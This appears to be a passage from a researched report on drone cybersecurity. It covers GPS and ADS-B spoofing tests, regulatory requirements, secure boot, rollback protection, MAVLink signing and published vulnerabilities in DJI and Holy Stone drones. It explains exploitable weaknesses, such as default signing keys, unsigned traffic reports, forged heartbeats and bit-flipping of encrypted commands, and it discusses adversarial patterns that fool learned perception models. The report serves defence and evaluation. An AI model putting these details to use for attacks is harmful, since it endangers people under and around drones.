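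The near-perfect result applies to a simplified drone. The simulation calculates each new position by multiplying velocity by time, and the policy receives the GNSS position with no navigation filter in between. Panda and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an unseen attack can reduce performance. This limit holds only if the attack disturbs the policy's reward estimates in much the same way as the last training stage did, and an attacker has no reason to meet that condition.

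### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a drone survives 60 simulated attacks without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If a drone completes about 60 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate under the test conditions is below about 5%. When no failures occur, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

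| Trials with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Researchers rarely repeat flight tests many times. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) tested a purpose-built drone in flight under GPS spoofing and three kinds of attack on its communications, repeating each scenario ten times. Li and colleagues used sound to turn a drone's camera towards the wrong person, and succeeded in six of ten flights. With so few flights, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 26% to 88%.

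The calculation also assumes that the flights are independent. If a team makes its 60 flights over six days, ten on each, and each day's weather and lighting almost entirely determine the result, it has closer to six independent trials, and the upper limit would be 39%.

Even 60 fully independent trials describe only the conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose that a false pattern always fools the drone when it approaches from within a particular 2-degree range of directions, and never otherwise. Sixty flights from random directions would miss that range entirely with probability

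(1 − 2/360)⁶⁰ ≈ 72%

The testers would probably find no failures and report a failure rate below 5%. That would be correct for random approaches, where the true rate is 0.6%. But an attacker who knew the range and could predict the drone's approach would succeed every time.

Testers need to report random trials separately from searches for successful attacks. Random trials estimate how often the drone fails in a defined range of conditions. A search that finds a repeatable collision proves that the drone is vulnerable within the attacker's stated limits, however many other flights ended safely. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how many attacks it tried and how capable it was of finding a damaging one. Testers can check that capability by planting a known weakness in the software and seeing whether the search finds it. After developers fix a weakness,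 testers have to repeat the search, because an attacker would also look for another.

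## What regulators and standards require

The way a regulator approves a drone determines how much protection against false signals it needs and who has to prove it. Most drones never get a type certificate, which airliners need and which a regulator issues after examining the design and the maker's tests. European and British regulators usually authorise the operation instead, judging the drone together with its crew, location and procedures. For routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the United States has proposed that makers declare that their drones meet standards accepted by the regulator.

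| Approval | What the regulator relies on | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Its own examination of the design and tests | Airliners, the highest-risk drones |
| Operational authorisation | The operator's risk assessment for a type of flight | Higher-risk drone flights in Europe and the UK |
| Airworthiness acceptance | The maker's declaration that the drone meets accepted standards | BVLOS drones under the proposed American rule |

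A declaration is quicker, but it leaves most of the technical decisions to standards writers. If a standard has no spoofing test, a manufacturer can truthfully declare compliance for a drone that nobody has tested against spoofing.

### Security duties in the proposed American rule

CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most American operators need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The proposed rule, Part 108, would replace these waivers for many flights. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, it would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and flying no higher than 400 feet. Lower-risk operators would need a permit, while those with larger fleets or bigger or faster drones would need an operating certificate, which involves a more thorough review. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025)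 adds that certificate holders would have to undergo validation testing.

According to Ryan, the White House has been reviewing the final rule since July 10, 2026. The rule was still unpublished on December 3, four days before Congress's deadline, so its details could change.

Proposed §108.875 would require manufacturers to protect a drone's equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that this term includes malware and the effects of external systems, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming. The FAA fact sheet describes the same duty as protection from "intentional electronic interference", which many readers would take to include jamming.

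Spoofing is harder to classify because a false satellite signal can affect the aircraft without the attacker having to break into its software. Neither the fact sheet nor the law firm's analysis says whether §108.875 would cover it. If it does, makers will need to show some protection against forged GPS and ADS-B signals; otherwise, they could comply just by securing their software and networks.

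The FAA did not propose a particular cybersecurity standard, but according to Crowell & Moring, it expects to accept one with requirements similar to those in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security. Companies can use the framework to identify threats and plan their response, but the framework doesn't limit how far a false GPS signal may move a drone before an alarm goes off.

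Operators would need written policies for preventing unauthorised access, limiting employees' access to networks and responding to attacks. They would have to review these policies every year and report within 96 hours any security incident that caused a loss of control or gave someone unauthorised access to their aircraft, facilities, networks or data.

The 96 hours would run from the time of the incident, even if the operator discovered it later. This could be a problem with gradual GPS spoofing, because the drone's log may show a normal flight along the planned route. The operator might not learn about the diversion until somebody on the ground complained.

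Under the proposal, companies that supply traffic data to drones would have to report unscheduled outages and unauthorised access to their systems. A company could pass a forged ADS-B message on to many drones without either of these occurring. The proposal would allow the FAA to address this by listing misleading traffic data as a reportable event in a company's certificate.

The FAA would also require operators to report unplanned landings, lost communications and malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area. These reports might reveal some attacks and would help fill the gap in the agency's information about interference with drones.

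### Right of way and electronic conspicuity

Current rules require small drones to give way to crewed aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this in some places for crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position by ADS-B or an approved alternative. The table shows who would have to give way.

| Crewed aircraft | Away from airports, outside the busiest airspace and densest areas | In Class B or C airspace, or over Category 5 areas |
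|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting its position | The drone | The drone |
| Not broadcasting | The crewed aircraft | The drone, which must be able to detect it |

Class B and C airspace surrounds busier airports. Category 5 is the highest of the proposed population-density levels. Drones would have to give way to any crewed aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.

An attack on ADS-B could therefore affect which aircraft is supposed to give way. If jamming stopped a crewed aircraft's broadcasts over farmland, a drone that relied on them would not detect the aircraft, whose pilot might still expect the drone to give way. A forged broadcast would make drones give way to an aircraft that did not exist.

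The FAA received about 3,100 comments on its 2025 proposal, and more than half discussed right of way. It held two listening sessions with drone makers and industry associations on January 6, 2026. At the end of the month, it reopened comments on right of way and electronic conspicuity for 14 days.

Many commenters wanted more crewed aircraft to broadcast their positions, and some said that requiring this at low altitude was the only viable way to manage collision risk. They were particularly interested in portable devices that cost less than ADS-B. Critics of the detection requirement argued that the equipment was too expensive and its safety value unproven. The drone industry is divided on the requirement, since Amazon wants it to apply in more places.

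Groups representing crewed aviation say the proposal shifts risk onto existing pilots. According to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), many of the proposal's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". The association represents agricultural pilots, who often fly low over the sparsely populated land where drones would not have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. According to CSIS, the wider argument is that owners of many older aircraft cannot reasonably install broadcasting equipment, so drones, as the newcomers, should be responsible for avoiding them.

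The FAA considered requiring ADS-B on crewed aircraft below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost. In its notice, it also objected that commenters who preferred detection by drones had not solved the practical problems that others raised. In the 2026 round, the FAA asked seven questions on topics including which devices were available, what standards they should meet and whether they should warn the pilot when they stop working. None was about how a drone could tell whether a broadcast was genuine.

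CSIS objects to using population density to decide where drones must detect silent aircraft. The number of people below affects how much harm a falling drone could do, but says little about how likely it is to hit another aircraft. A simple model makes the difference clear. If aircraft move independently and do not avoid each other, the expected rate of near mid-air collisions is roughly

rate = n·A·v

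where n is the number of crewed aircraft per cubic kilometre, A is the frontal area of the near-collision zone around the drone, and v is the relative speed. The zone extends 500 feet to each side and 100 feet above and below, so A is about 0.019 square kilometres. Suppose that one crop-spraying aircraft is working below 500 feet in an area 10 kilometres square, and that v is 200 kilometres per hour. The rate is then about one near mid-air collision for every four hours that the drone flies there, even if nobody lives in the area.

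CSIS recommends wider use of electronic conspicuity. It also recommends requiring detection that doesn't rely on broadcasts wherever a drone has a meaningful chance of meeting an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. Such detection would also provide some protection against an attacker who suppresses an aircraft's broadcasts.

### Risk assessment in Europe and the UK

European and British regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for many drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules. It comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities that includes EASA and the FAA, according to Autonomy Global's *Securing the Skies*.

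Under SORA, the operator describes the planned flights, then assesses the risk to people on the ground and the risk of meeting other aircraft. The two risks together determine a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. Operators at higher levels must meet stricter safety objectives with stronger evidence. For each objective, SORA separates integrity (how much a measure reduces the risk) from assurance (how certain the regulator can be that it works).

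EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) added SORA version 2.5 to the agency's accepted ways of complying with European drone rules and kept its guidance on version 2.0 in force. SORA assesses ground and air risk separately, but the air risk assessment still takes some account of population. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) defines a "rural area", a category used in assessing air risk, as airspace outside populated areas and away from the traffic zones around aerodromes.

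British rules require operators to protect their flights from unlawful interference and unauthorised access. UK CAA's *Guidance on Cyber Safety Objectives for Specific Category Operations* (2025) includes jamming and spoofing in its definition of unauthorised access. The guidance builds on a JARUS cybersecurity extension and forms part of the accepted way to comply with the UK's version of SORA. For satellite navigation, it sets these requirements:

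| SAIL | Protection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | "Basic threat mitigations" | The operator's declaration |
| III and IV | Jamming detection, several satellite constellations, and monitoring of signal strength, satellites and time | Supporting documents |
| V and VI | The same as for III and IV | Validation by a competent third party |

Jamming detection is compulsory from SAIL III, but the guidance does not specifically require spoofing detection. The monitoring might catch an abrupt spoofing takeover but could easily miss a gradual one. The guidance also doesn't specify how quickly the software must detect an attack or how many false alarms it may raise. Moving from SAIL IV to SAIL V therefore makes the evidence more reliable but adds no technical protection for satellite navigation.

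A more useful requirement is that probable attacks should not make the drone leave its operational volume, the space the operator has planned to keep it in. Testers can check this whatever method the attacker uses. If the edge of the volume is 30 metres from the route, a false position that drifts by 0.25 metres per second could carry the drone across the edge in two minutes. A cumulative test can miss a drift that slow, so the drone would need another check, such as comparing GPS with a camera.

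From SAIL III, operators also have to evaluate whether their protections work, using an acceptable industry standard. At SAIL V and VI, the standard must be a recognised aeronautical one. The UK CAA does not prescribe particular spoofing tests, so two operators at the same level could test very different attacks.

The guidance includes a sample risk assessment that multiplies the probability of an attack by its impact, although nobody has good data on how often people will attack drones. It also tells applicants to ignore implausible scenarios and "highly complex chains of events". This keeps the work manageable for a small company. But applicants might decide that jamming GPS and then projecting a false pattern for the camera is too complex to consider, even though the jamming makes the projection more effective.

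The appendix on sensors lists false GPS, ADS-B and collision avoidance signals as threats. The only protection it suggests is a receiver that uses several constellations and frequencies, which does not help against forged aircraft signals. The guidance also requires operators to keep flight logs from SAIL II and to check them for anomalies from SAIL III. Investigators could use the logs to find slow spoofing after a flight if they include raw data from several sensors, since a log of only the final position estimate could repeat the false position.

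For riskier flights in the European Union, EASA also examines the drone itself. It verifies the design at SAIL IV and requires a type certificate at SAIL V and VI. Its special condition sets design requirements for drones of up to 600 kilograms. These mostly specify the result a design must achieve, so the maker and EASA still have to agree on suitable tests.

The EU's information security rules for aviation, known as Part-IS, apply to organisations. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies the two regulations as 2022/1645 and 2023/203. Covered organisations must find and reduce information security risks that could affect flight safety, and must detect and report incidents. They include U-space service providers and many approved aircraft designers, but generally not operators with only a SORA-based authorisation. Part-IS could require a traffic data company to consider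 the risk of forged messages, but it does not limit how wrong a drone's position may be.

### The airworthiness security process

The phrase "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions" comes from the security standards for certified aircraft. The American standards organisation RTCA publishes the main standard as DO-326A, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-202A. It describes how a manufacturer should find and reduce security risks during design and show the results to a regulator.

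Suppose a manufacturer applies the process to a delivery drone that receives its routes by radio:

1. **Plan.** The manufacturer agrees with the regulator on what work it will do and what evidence it will provide.
2. **Security scope.** Engineers list the systems that affect safety, every connection to the outside, and the people and equipment they assume are trustworthy. The route link is one of these connections.
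3. **Risk assessment.** They work out what an attacker could cause through each connection. A forged route could send the drone into a building, so they combine the severity of that outcome with an estimate of how easily someone could achieve it.
4. **Security measures.** If the risk is too high, they change the design, for example by making the drone reject routes without a valid signature. They then assess the risk again, including any new problems the change has created.
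5. **Effectiveness.** Testers check that the measure works as designed and try to get around it.
6. **Evidence.** The manufacturer summarises the remaining risks and the test results for the regulator.

DO-356A/ED-203A gives methods for risk assessment and testing. DO-355A/ED-204A covers the period after an aircraft enters service, when operators have to maintain its security and respond to newly discovered weaknesses.

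The process could work for spoofing if engineers included the GNSS antenna and the ADS-B receiver in the security scope. They would then treat an undetected false position as a dangerous outcome and look for ways to prevent it. If they assumed that satellite signals were trustworthy, the later steps would not reveal the problem. Engineers still have to consider jamming in their ordinary safety analysis, because the drone must cope with losing GPS whatever the cause.

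This process applies to drones mainly through type certification or when a regulator asks for it. It could provide the kind of aeronautical standard that the UK guidance calls for when an operation is approved at SAIL V or VI. In Australia, CASA's *Airworthiness cybersecurity remotely piloted aircraft systems* advises drone designers, manufacturers and operators on the same kind of threat. Part 108 would not require DO-326A, and manufacturers might be able to use a simpler standard based on the NIST framework.

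### Where detect-and-avoid standards left out spoofing

In its 2023 A44 study of GPS and ADS-B risks, ASSURE reviewed the standards for detecting other aircraft. It concluded that standards bodies did not know about its work on jamming and spoofing and had not taken it into account. Most of the standards it examined were for drones weighing 1,320 pounds or more. It found that only two of the standards from RTCA's detect-and-avoid committee, DO-365 and DO-381, specifically mentioned GPS and ADS-B. The edition of DO-365 it reviewed did not apply to small drones below 500 feet.

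The ASTM F3442 standard is more relevant to delivery drones. It covers aircraft up to 25 feet across and slower than 100 knots, although ASSURE's recommendations mistakenly group it with standards for large drones. It sets limits on collision risk and lets the developer choose the sensors. One common measure for such limits is the risk ratio:

RR = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

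Suppose that a drone relies only on ADS-B and has a risk ratio of 0.1 when every other aircraft broadcasts its true position. If someone suppresses the broadcasts in 5% of encounters, and the system gives no protection in those, the average rises to

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

The average risk ratio still looks fairly good, but it is 1 in the encounters the attacker chose. The measure can also miss a fake aircraft, because the drone cannot collide with it. Testers would need to put a real aircraft or obstacle nearby to see whether avoiding the fake one created a new danger.

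ASSURE concluded that the standards bodies had not considered its findings. This is partly because RTCA published the ACAS Xu standard in December 2020, almost three years before ASSURE's final report. ACAS Xu also already included some protection, because it validates ADS-B positions before using them.

Some of ASSURE's proposed protections were not ready to become requirements. ASSURE strongly recommended Eichelberger's Collective Detection, a way of processing satellite signals that is meant to detect false signals and recover the real ones, but its simulation needed more work to prove the method valid. ASSURE also acknowledged that none of the protections it studied had been fully vetted.

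RTCA has since revised DO-365, and developers of the newer ACAS Xr have kept working on the problem of false positions, but Sagetech's 2025 flight tests still did not check direction. A drone whose own GPS is spoofed also needs separate protection.

### Rules for learned models

Safety standards for conventional aviation software require engineers to trace the code back to written requirements. This doesn't work well for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. EASA has therefore developed an approach called learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will work, show that the training data cover them, and test how the model responds when its inputs change.

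Under the paper, developers test robustness to noise, unusual scenes and other difficult conditions as part of learning assurance, and deal with attacks on the model separately, as an information security risk. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal guidance based on this work. SAE International and EUROCAE have also been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation systems that use machine learning. It is mainly a development process covering data, training and verification. In such a process, robustness chiefly means reliable performance across the expected operating conditions, so a developer would still need a separate security assessment for adversarial patterns.

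The difference affects how testers measure success. For natural variation, they can estimate the probability of an error over the conditions the drone is likely to meet:

P(f(x) is wrong) ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x is an image from normal operation and ε is the highest acceptable error rate. For a deliberate attack, the requirement has to cover every pattern δ within the attacker's stated limits:

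f(x with δ added) is right for every δ in Δ

where Δ is the set of those patterns. Suppose that one pattern in a million fools the model. An error rate that low might be acceptable if patterns occurred at random. But an attacker testing 100 patterns a second on a copy of the model would find one in about three hours on average, and could then print it and use it repeatedly.

The UK CAA guidance says less about learned models. It warns about manipulated, incomplete or biased training data, and the CAA considers it too early to recommend much beyond a thorough assessment of the model and its training. Its suggestions include checking where the data came from and using a model that operators cannot change.

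These measures make tampering harder, but they do not stop someone from fooling an untampered model with a printed pattern. The guidance also suggests that using the same unchangeable code on every drone tends to improve security. Identical code makes a fleet easier to check and update, but it also means that someone could buy one drone, find a pattern that fools its model and use it against all the others.

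## How firmware and data links are protected in practice

A drone manufacturer needs to prevent anyone else from changing the drone's software and ensure that the drone accepts commands only from its operator. Phones and other computers have used the necessary checks for years, but some drones lack them and others have them switched off.

### From a hardware key to a signed update

Secure boot is a series of checks that a computer makes each time it starts. Each program checks the next before running it, which is why engineers call the series a chain of trust. The first check has to rely on something that nobody can change, usually a public key in the chip's read-only memory. Raspberry Pi uses this design in one of its small computers, where the company signs the first programs that run and the customer signs the operating system with its own key.

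| Stage | What the drone checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chip starts | The bootloader's signature, against a key in the hardware | The chip has no such key, or an open debug port bypasses the check |
| The bootloader runs | The flight software's signature | The bootloader trusts a key that outsiders have |
| The flight software loads its data | Signatures on models, maps and settings | The software accepts unsigned files |
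| An update arrives | The new software's signature and version number | The drone accepts an old version with a known flaw |

To sign firmware m, the manufacturer computes its hash H(m), a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of m changes. It then uses its private key to produce a signature σ that fits only that hash. The drone runs the firmware if

Verify(public key, H(m), σ) = valid

An attacker gains nothing by reading the public key out of the drone.

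PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot* describes how the open-source autopilot checks the firmware's signature before starting it. If the signature is wrong, the drone stays in the bootloader and never starts the flight software. The feature is optional, and PX4's example uses a test key whose private half is in the public source code. If a manufacturer forgot to replace that key, anyone could sign firmware that its drones would accept. Trusted Firmware, an open-source project for securing small processors, also publishes a default key pair.

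ArduPilot, the other main open-source autopilot, has a similar option, described in *Creating Tamperproof Firmware*. ArduPilot adds its own key to the manufacturer's so that a senior developer can rescue a drone if the manufacturer loses its keys. The drone's security then also depends on how well ArduPilot protects its key.

PX4 stores the trusted key it uses to verify firmware in the bootloader. Someone with access to an exposed debug port can therefore replace both the bootloader and the key. Storing the key in the chip's hardware would make the replacement detectable.

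Software with a valid signature can still be faulty, because the signature only proves who released it. In December 2024, an update gave an Amazon MK30 an incorrect altitude reading before the drone crashed. That update would have passed a signature check if Amazon had signed it.

### Why old versions are dangerous

Firmware signatures normally do not expire. If version 6 fixes a serious flaw in version 5, version 5 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can start an update could reinstall it and exploit the flaw.

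Rollback protection adds a second condition:

version(m) ≥ minimum version

The version number has to be inside the signed part of the firmware, or an attacker could edit it. The drone stores the lowest version it will accept in memory whose value can only increase, and raises that minimum once the new version has started successfully.

Enforcing a minimum firmware version can prevent a manufacturer from undoing a faulty update. To keep that option, the manufacturer can raise the minimum only after fixing a security flaw. If version 6 fixed such a flaw and version 7 has a bug, the drone can return to version 6 but not to version 5. If the minimum blocks the older version, the manufacturer has to release the old code again under a new version number.

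Neither PX4's guide nor ArduPilot's describes a version check, so a manufacturer that uses them should not assume that secure boot includes rollback protection.

### Models, maps and calibration

An attacker can change what a drone perceives without modifying its program, because maps, sensor calibration and the weights of learned models are often stored in separate files. If secure boot checks only the program, the drone will start normally even if an attacker has altered those files.

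Changing one number in a model can be enough. Suppose a detector computes its confidence that an aircraft is present as

confidence = 1/(1 + e^−(s + b))

where s depends on the image and b is a learned constant. With b at 0, an aircraft that gives s = 2.2 gets a confidence of 90%. If someone lowers b to −3, the confidence falls to 31%, and a detector with a 50% threshold misses the aircraft.

Calibration errors can be just as serious. The distance a stereo camera calculates is proportional to the stored value for the gap between its lenses. If someone changes that value from 0.10 to 0.15 metres, a wall 8 metres away appears to be 12 metres away. A drone flying towards the wall at 10 metres per second would hit it in 0.8 seconds, but its software would calculate 1.2 seconds.

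The manufacturer can sign model files the same way it signs firmware. PX4 is adding support for firmware made of several separately signed parts, and a similar arrangement could cover a model. The signature would show that nobody had changed the weights since the manufacturer signed them. It would not reveal a trojan planted during training, because the manufacturer would have signed the trojan too.

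Calibration data is harder to sign because it differs between drones and can change after a repair. The drone could accept new values only from an authorised technician and reject any outside a plausible range. *Firmware code checksum, parameter checksum, and RSA firmware signing support*, a forum post by an ArduPilot user, describes Indian approval as requiring signed firmware and a separate checksum for parameters. A checksum can reveal tampering only if the drone or an inspector compares it with a protected record.

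Maps change often, so they need an expiry date as well as a signature. Without an expiry date, an attacker could supply a genuine map from last year that omits a new crane. Sharifi and colleagues recommend signing and timestamping the data and comparing several providers. If the drone cannot verify the data, it should fly more cautiously or return to base.

Ghazanfari and colleagues list Merkle-tree integrity checks for air taxis' navigation databases. The provider hashes each map tile, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and signs that hash. A drone can then check a single tile without downloading and checking the whole map, which would be slow. With 1,024 tiles, it needs only ten other hashes and the signed one.

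### What each protection does for the command link

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading commands, but it doesn't always keep them from changing commands. Many ciphers combine each bit p of the message with a secret bit k:

c = p ⊕ k

In the encryption c = p ⊕ k, the ciphertext bit c is 0 if the message bit p and the key bit k are equal, and 1 if they differ. An attacker who flips c in transit also flips p after decryption, even without knowing p or k. In binary, 60 and 124 differ by one bit, so an attacker who knew where the height was in a message could change 60 metres to 124.

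Authentication prevents this by adding a tag that only someone with the right key can compute. An attacker can still record a genuine "land" command with its tag and resend it later, so the drone also needs a freshness check, such as a timestamp or a counter. As with satellite signals, none of these protections prevents jamming.

### MAVLink message signing

MAVLink is an open protocol that PX4, ArduPilot and many ground stations use to exchange messages. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* defines the tag as

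tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link number + timestamp)

Here + means joining the data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. There are 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) possible tags, so an attacker guessing at random 1,000 times a second would need about 8,900 years on average to get one right.

The drone rejects a message if its timestamp is older than that of the last message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the drone saves the time when it shuts down properly, but most people pull out the battery instead, so the saved time on restarting is usually that of the last key change. Until the drone gets the correct time from GPS or a new signed message, it might accept a recording of an old message.

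With MAVLink signing, all the devices share one secret key, so a drone can tell that a message came from a device with the key, but not which one. The key is in a file on the drone's memory card, so anyone who takes the card can copy it. Signing does not encrypt messages, so outsiders can still read them.

PX4 has to accept some unsigned messages because the devices that send them cannot sign. In June 2026, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, it accepted unsigned traffic reports on every link, so someone with access to the telemetry radio could have sent reports of nonexistent aircraft even with signing on. By November, PX4 accepted them only on links set up for a traffic receiver.

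In June, PX4 accepted a new key only over a USB cable. It now accepts the first key over any link, so someone else could install a key before the operator does and lock the operator out. The PX4 project tells operators to install the key over a trusted connection before using the drone on an untrusted one.

The biggest weakness is that signing is off until somebody installs a key. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that without signing, anyone who can send messages to the drone can change its settings, replace its route or stop its motors. Dolev Aviv of Cyviation reported this to CISA, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026). CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) lists emergency services and defence among the affected sectors, and NVD's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) rates the severity 9.3 out of 10.

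The PX4 project says it leaves the link open by default to simplify development and testing. It leaves the drone's manufacturer to secure the link with signing, an encrypted radio or a private network. That is reasonable for a development kit but risky for a finished product, whose buyer may never learn that the setting exists. Sharifi and colleagues report that few operators use MAVLink signing, and the PX4 project says nobody has audited its implementation.

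### Commercial links

DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, uses its own radio link, OcuSync, on many models. The company says the link encrypts traffic in both directions with AES-256, a strong standard cipher. How the link rejects altered or replayed commands depends on the way DJI uses the cipher, which can't be determined from the cipher's name alone.

Encryption does not help if an attacker controls a device at one end of the link. Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues found in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (2023) that a compromised phone connected to the controller could send harmful commands to the drone. The controller passed them on over the normal link, so the attacker did not have to break the encryption.

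Mobile networks are another option for the data link, especially for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). *Overview of Security of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (Vanderveen, 2023) explains that 5G checks the identity of both the drone and the ground station and protects their traffic over the air from being read or altered. It still lists jamming among the main threats.

### When the link is lost

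Some radios resist jamming by hopping between channels in a sequence that the jammer does not know. If a jammer blocks 20 of a link's 80 channels, the link loses about 25% of its messages. Sending each command three times on randomly chosen channels cuts the loss to 0.25³, or 1.6%. This does not work if the jammer covers every channel or can follow the hops.

If no messages get through for a set time, the drone follows its lost-link procedure. A short wait causes unnecessary returns after brief dropouts, while a long one leaves the drone flying without supervision. A drone moving at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres during a ten-second wait.

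| Response | What it depends on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A position or speed measurement, and battery power | Drifting if someone also jams GPS |
| Return home | A correct position and a clear route | Following a false GPS signal |
| Land at once | A correct height and clear ground | Landing on people, traffic or water |
| Continue the route | A correct position and working collision avoidance | Nobody can intervene if something goes wrong |

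The safest response to a lost command link depends on where the drone is. Landing may be best over an empty field and worst over a motorway, so the operator should choose a response for each part of the route. Jamming often affects the command link and GPS together, so the operator also needs a procedure that does not rely on satellite navigation.

An attacker may also be able to hide the loss of the link. PX4 uses regular "heartbeat" messages to check that other systems are still connected, and accepts them unsigned even when signing is on. An attacker who blocked the ground station's commands but got forged heartbeats through could make the link appear to work. Counting only signed messages when checking the link would prevent this.

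### What researchers found in commercial drones

Schiller and colleagues examined three DJI drones (the Mini 2, Mavic Air 2 and Mavic 2 Pro) and a controller, and repeated some tests on the newer Mavic 3. They studied the firmware by hand and sent the drones millions of automatically generated commands, watching for crashes and for unexpected changes in DJI's phone app. They found 16 vulnerabilities in four of the five devices, including some that could make a drone fall out of the sky. An attacker could exploit 14 of the 16 through the operator's phone.

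The most serious flaw, which DJI rated critical, involved secure boot. A radio chip checked its firmware's signature correctly, then read an unsigned configuration file that could change the firmware in memory. Exploiting the flaw required physical access to the drone or its controller.

DJI fixed all 16 vulnerabilities, according to a press release that Ruhr University Bochum (2023) corrected on March 3. The original version said that the company had "taken steps towards fixing them". A fix protects only drones whose owners have installed it, and rollback protection stops an attacker from removing it.

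The team also decoded DroneID, a broadcast that gives the positions of a DJI drone and its pilot. DJI had twice told journalists that DroneID was encrypted, but it was not. The prototype receiver worked only within about 10 metres, although the researchers had not tried to maximise its range.

Cheaper drones can have much less protection. In *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones*, More, Sudhakaran and Carvalho (2026) read the memory of three Holy Stone models. They got valid firmware from two, the HS175D and HS720, and detected no encryption or signatures in either. The HS175D also used old software with known vulnerabilities, and most of its programs lacked standard defences against memory attacks.

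The study by More and colleagues did not test whether the drones would run altered firmware or had rollback protection, so the missing signatures suggest, but do not prove, that the drones lack secure boot. The study does not report a response or a fix from Holy Stone.

The security company IOActive measured electromagnetic signals from a drone's circuit to try to extract the key to the drone's firmware, according to ASIS International's *Flight Path Compromised*. After several days, the researchers put the chance of bypassing the signature check at less than 0.5%. This suggests that the protection resists that technique, but other physical attacks might work better.

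Sharifi and colleagues describe a drone whose Wi-Fi command link used WEP, an obsolete form of encryption that attackers can easily break. Researchers injected control commands into the link.

### Documented protections and marketing claims

A manufacturer's statement that its drones have secure boot is weaker evidence than the result of trying to install altered firmware. DJI's *Drone Security White Paper* describes protected hardware and certified encryption, and DroneDJ, citing it, reports that unauthorised firmware cannot be loaded. DroneXL (2025) likewise presents secure boot and AES-256 as features of consumer models. Both articles repeat DJI's account without testing it.

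Some of DJI's claims have outside support, but its scope is limited. According to DJI's *Security Audits & Certifications*, the company's encryption module passed FIPS 140-2, an American government standard, at Level 1 in 2022. Level 1 is the lowest of four levels and requires little protection against physical tampering. DJI states in the module's published security policy that testing took place on one type of chip. The certificate does not establish that every part of a drone uses the module correctly.

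sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026) examined the rest of DJI's list. Two certificates cover only FlightHub 2, a cloud service, and three are for a robot vacuum cleaner. sUAS News considers the individual tests legitimate but objects to presenting limited findings as proof that the products are secure.

DJI also lists a 2024 audit of the Mavic 3T, but says the findings concerned where flight data goes. *Addressing data security concerns with DJI drones*, a blog post by the drone dealer heliguy, reports that in May 2026 the security company OnDefend found no critical vulnerabilities in DJI products. This is useful evidence about the products and methods in the test, but not about later software or attacks that nobody tried.

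| Protection | Best evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PX4 and ArduPilot secure boot | Public code and instructions | Whether a particular manufacturer has switched it on |
| MAVLink signing in PX4 | Public specification and code | Whether the operator uses it, and whether PX4's code has flaws |
| DJI's encryption module | Government certificate | Whether the rest of the drone uses it correctly |
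| DJI's secure boot | Company documents and outside research | Whether current models have flaws like the one DJI fixed |
| Holy Stone firmware signatures | Researchers detected none in two models | Whether other models have them |

Two American schemes, Blue UAS and Green UAS, assess drones' cybersecurity and the origin of their components. Blue UAS lists drones approved for the Defense Department, while Green UAS, run by the trade association AUVSI, is for other customers. A listing is better evidence than an advertisement, but it does not by itself show whether a drone rejects old firmware or replayed commands. Buyers should ask for the test report and check which model, software version and attacks it covers.

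### Which protections stop which attacks

Signed firmware and encrypted links protect the drone's software and its communication with the operator. GPS signals, ADS-B messages and light reach the drone through other channels, so genuine software can still act on false data. Signing this data inside the drone does not help, because an ADS-B receiver that signed every traffic report it sent to the autopilot would also sign the forged ones.

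In the table, "authenticated link" means one that also checks freshness.

| Attack | Signed firmware | Signed data files | Encrypted link | Authenticated link | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Yes | No | No | No | Locked debug ports |
| Old firmware with a known flaw | No | No | No | No | Rollback protection |
| Altered model, map or calibration | Only if the signature covers the file | Yes | No | No | Limits on plausible values |
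| Eavesdropping on commands | No | No | Yes | No | Sending less sensitive data |
| Forged commands | No | No | Not reliably | Yes, unless the attacker has the key | Securing phones and controllers |
| Replayed commands | No | No | No | Yes | A reliable clock or counter |
| Jammed command link | No | No | No | No | Channel hopping and a safe lost-link procedure |
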